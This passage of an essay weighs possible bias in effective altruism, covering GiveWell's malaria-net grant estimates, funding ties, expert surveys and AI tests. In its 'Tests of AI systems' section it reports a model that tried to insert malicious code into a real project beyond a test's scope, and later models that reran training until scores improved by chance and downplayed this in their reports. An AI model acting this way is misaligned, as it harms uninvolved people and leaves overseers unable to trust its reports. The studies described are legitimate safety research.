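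GiveWell's estimates build on that review. In May 2026 it approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that the grant will avert 67,000 deaths, which works out to about $4,100 each. An older GiveWell table gave a cost of $5,500 per life saved by nets in 2021.

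Several inputs to the new figure are debatable. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional, because the Global Fund, the world's largest malaria funder, would otherwise have bought some itself. GiveWell averages three estimates (6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%) of the share of Congolese children who die before the age of five. It estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of those deaths, and admits that this could be off by 30% in either direction. Researchers in Sierra Leone, where malaria is also very common, examined tissue from children who had died and found that malaria had contributed to 43% of the deaths. If 43% is right for the DRC too, and nothing else changes, saving a life costs a little over $5,300. GiveWell could have set the 56% too high because it wanted to look effective, but anyone can replace that number and see how much the result changes.

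GiveWell also states how unsure it is. Its best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, and it normally funds anything above 6 times. But the 25th percentile in its analysis is 5.4, so there is at least a one in four chance that the grant falls below the bar. An organisation that only wanted to impress donors would probably have left that out.

GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a newer check. Congolese provinces hand out nets at different times, so GiveWell's researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border where only one side had recently received nets. Nets reduced malaria infections and child deaths. GiveWell hired an outside researcher to repeat the analysis and plans to submit it for peer review. GiveWell also compares the results of some finished grants with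 its predictions, according to its *Podcast Episode 29*.

Readers still have to take some of the work on trust. Five of the 20 sources listed for the grant are unpublished, including the Against Malaria Foundation's account of how much money the DRC lacks. The foundation, which receives the grant, also reviewed GiveWell's page about the grant.

The comparison between nets and other kinds of help depends on moral weights, which are numbers for how much one good thing is worth compared with another. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — Support for ITN Campaigns in DRC (June 2024)* rated an earlier grant about 11 times as cost-effective as giving poor people cash. For this estimate, GiveWell had to decide how much extra income is worth as much as a child's life, which no trial can settle. It has drawn on surveys of its donors and staff, and of nearly 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya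 and Ghana. The people surveyed in Kenya and Ghana gave saving lives more weight compared with income than GiveWell had. If GiveWell values a life twice as highly as it should, the 11 falls to roughly 5.5, and nets still beat cash. Bias in the weights is therefore unlikely to reverse the ranking of nets above cash, though it could reverse the ranking of two programmes with similar scores.

### Tests of AI systems

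Outsiders can read the methods and results of experiments on AI models, but few can repeat them, because that often requires special access to the models. One example is *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, published in October 2026. That July, AISI had been testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The paper says that no real-world harm resulted.

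To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). As they gave the model more evidence that the maintainer was a real person, it more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real. When they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do real harm.

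Most people outside AISI have to trust its account of the transcripts, because it released the full versions to only a few researchers. Some of those researchers work for Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to find fault with AISI's account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) nonetheless confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI is also giving access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for an independent review. The incident also embarrassed AISI, because its own precautions had failed, but an institute that exists to study dangerous AI has something to gain from finding examples of it.

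Interpreting the results takes more judgement than collecting them. Järviniemi and colleagues decided which of the model's reasons for attacking counted as invalid, and they left one model out of this part of the study because it recognised too often that it was in a simulation. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The researchers report all this, so a sceptic can dispute it. But the study concerns how models behave in hacking exercises, and someone who cites it as evidence that AI will wipe out humanity is relying on several further steps that nobody has tested.

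### Extinction and the choice of causes

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Both can read the same papers, so most of the difference must come from judgement.

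Small biases in judgement can greatly change an estimate of the chance of extinction. Suppose that extinction requires five things to happen, and that an unbiased person would give each a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all five is about 3%. A forecaster who leans towards disaster and says 60% each time gets about 8%, while one who leans the other way and says 40% gets about 1%. An answer of 60% isn't obviously wrong, yet the two forecasters' results differ by a factor of nearly eight. Averaging a hundred forecasts helps if the forecasters lean in different directions, but if they all want the same thing, the average will be biased too.

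The choice between causes is even more sensitive to the donor's assumptions. Suppose a donor with $100 million is choosing between bed nets and AI safety. At $4,100 a life, nets would save about 24,000 people. With eight billion people alive, AI safety would match that if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million. No one can observe whether a grant has done this, so the donor has to guess. A donor who guesses 30 in a million will think AI safety ten times as good as nets, and one who guesses 0.3 in a million will think it a tenth as good. If the donor also counts a trillion future people, a reduction of about 1 in 40 million is enough to match nets.

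A person who wanted to work on AI because it was exciting or prestigious could easily settle on 30 in a million without making a mistake that a colleague would notice. A person who preferred to work on malaria because it felt more solid could settle on 0.3 in a million just as easily. The need claim and the status claim are most damaging here because there is so little evidence to correct a biased guess, but neither claim shows which guess is right.

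### Results the community might not have wanted

In 2025 METR, an organisation close to people in AI safety, published evidence that AI is not about to transform the world. Such evidence should be rare if people in AI safety need to believe that it is. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. It then decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. Afterwards they still believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

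AI tools are much better now, so the trial doesn't reliably show how they affect programmers today. It is still useful evidence about METR, which is best known for tracking how quickly AI's abilities are growing. The trial is also a reason to be cautious about forecasts of extinction, because the programmers misjudged how AI had affected work they had just finished, and those forecasts are about something far less familiar.

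Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave each of two leading models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train AI (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their inventions with a method that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The better model achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. The other achieved no real improvement. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

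People who fear deceptive AI could welcome part of this result, because both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their reports. Many people in AI safety would also be relieved to learn that they have more time. So the two results count against the idea that the community always reports whatever makes AI look most powerful, but less clearly against the idea that it prefers alarming news.

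People with a different outlook reached a similar conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two separate case studies and appeared on a website whose founders argue that AI is a normal technology. When groups that disagree about the danger agree about what today's models can do, a shared motive probably doesn't explain the agreement. They may still disagree about what comes next. A month after Epoch AI's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier, based on other evidence.

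Readers also can't tell from two published results how many unwelcome ones went unpublished. This would be easier to judge if METR and Epoch AI announced their large experiments in advance.

### Who pays and who reviews

A few donors and organisations provide much of the funding, and some also check one another's work. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, is supplying $212 million of the $276 million for nets in the DRC. The money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly double what it gave to them in the previous ten years combined. GiveWell expects to make more than $1 billion in grants in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025.

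This is strong evidence that EA's largest funder has not dropped poverty for a more fashionable cause. But it also puts pressure on GiveWell, which has to spend more than twice as much as the year before and so needs to find many more good grants. The easiest way to do that is to judge borderline ones generously. GiveWell may also find it awkward to tell such a large donor that a favourite programme doesn't work. Its reviews of finished grants are the best protection against these pressures, provided it publishes the unfavourable ones and someone else picks which grants to review.

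The ties among AI researchers are similar. UK AISI has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. It also paid for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Few people have the skills for this work, so these ties aren't sinister. But colleagues who hire, fund and review one another can share a mistake for years without anyone pointing it out, especially if criticism might lose somebody a grant. Cremer and Kemp say some people feared this when the two were writing their own criticism.

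These funding ties matter more when outsiders can't check the results for themselves. Even if Coefficient Giving had paid for every study of malaria nets, a sceptical health ministry could still count how many children had malaria before and after a distribution. There is no similar count for checking estimates of extinction risk.

### Whether outsiders agree

Another check is whether people who gain no friends, purpose or standing from AI safety also think AI is dangerous. If they do, those rewards can't be the only reason anyone believes it.

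Field asked 111 people with training or experience in AI how much they agreed with nine statements. Most were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Even if every safety researcher agreed, leaving them out would lower the figure only to about 75%.

The statement is mild, though. In the same survey 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve researchers' concern. The survey therefore supports doing some research on catastrophic risks, but it doesn't support putting the chance of doom at 95%.

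The low response rate is a bigger problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. People who care about AI safety were probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. If experts who agreed with the statement were three times as likely to reply as those who didn't, the true share who agree would be about 53%. Field also cites a survey of thousands of researchers who had published at a leading AI conference, in which roughly 40% saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. At least a substantial minority of AI researchers take the danger seriously.

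The wider public also seems to see a risk. In the *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Most of them know little about how AI works, so the poll is very weak evidence that they are right. It is better evidence about motives, because hardly any of them can have come to the belief through a job at an AI safety organisation or a wish to impress effective altruists.

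One objection is that the community helped to create these opinions. Its donors pay for research, advocacy and training, and its members write widely read books and forecasts. Field's survey came out of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also supplied most of the safety researchers who took part. If an expert worries about AI only because she trusted a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, her opinion adds no independent evidence to his.

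The objection is partly right, and it applies more to the poll than to the survey. An expert who reads an argument can test it against what she knows, so her agreement is some evidence for it. Field's results also suggest that many experts hadn't learned their views from the community's writings. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", one of the community's central arguments, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. But the experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it can't show whether the arguments persuade people who encounter them or people who are already worried seek them out.

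Some prominent outsiders came to worry about AI without the community's help. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose we didn't really want. Neither could have known about today's models, so their warnings show only that the idea doesn't depend on EA's funding or friendships. Geoffrey Hinton is a more useful case. He has said he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but the abilities of recent language models persuaded him otherwise. Other experts can test the same models and judge whether they justify his change of mind.
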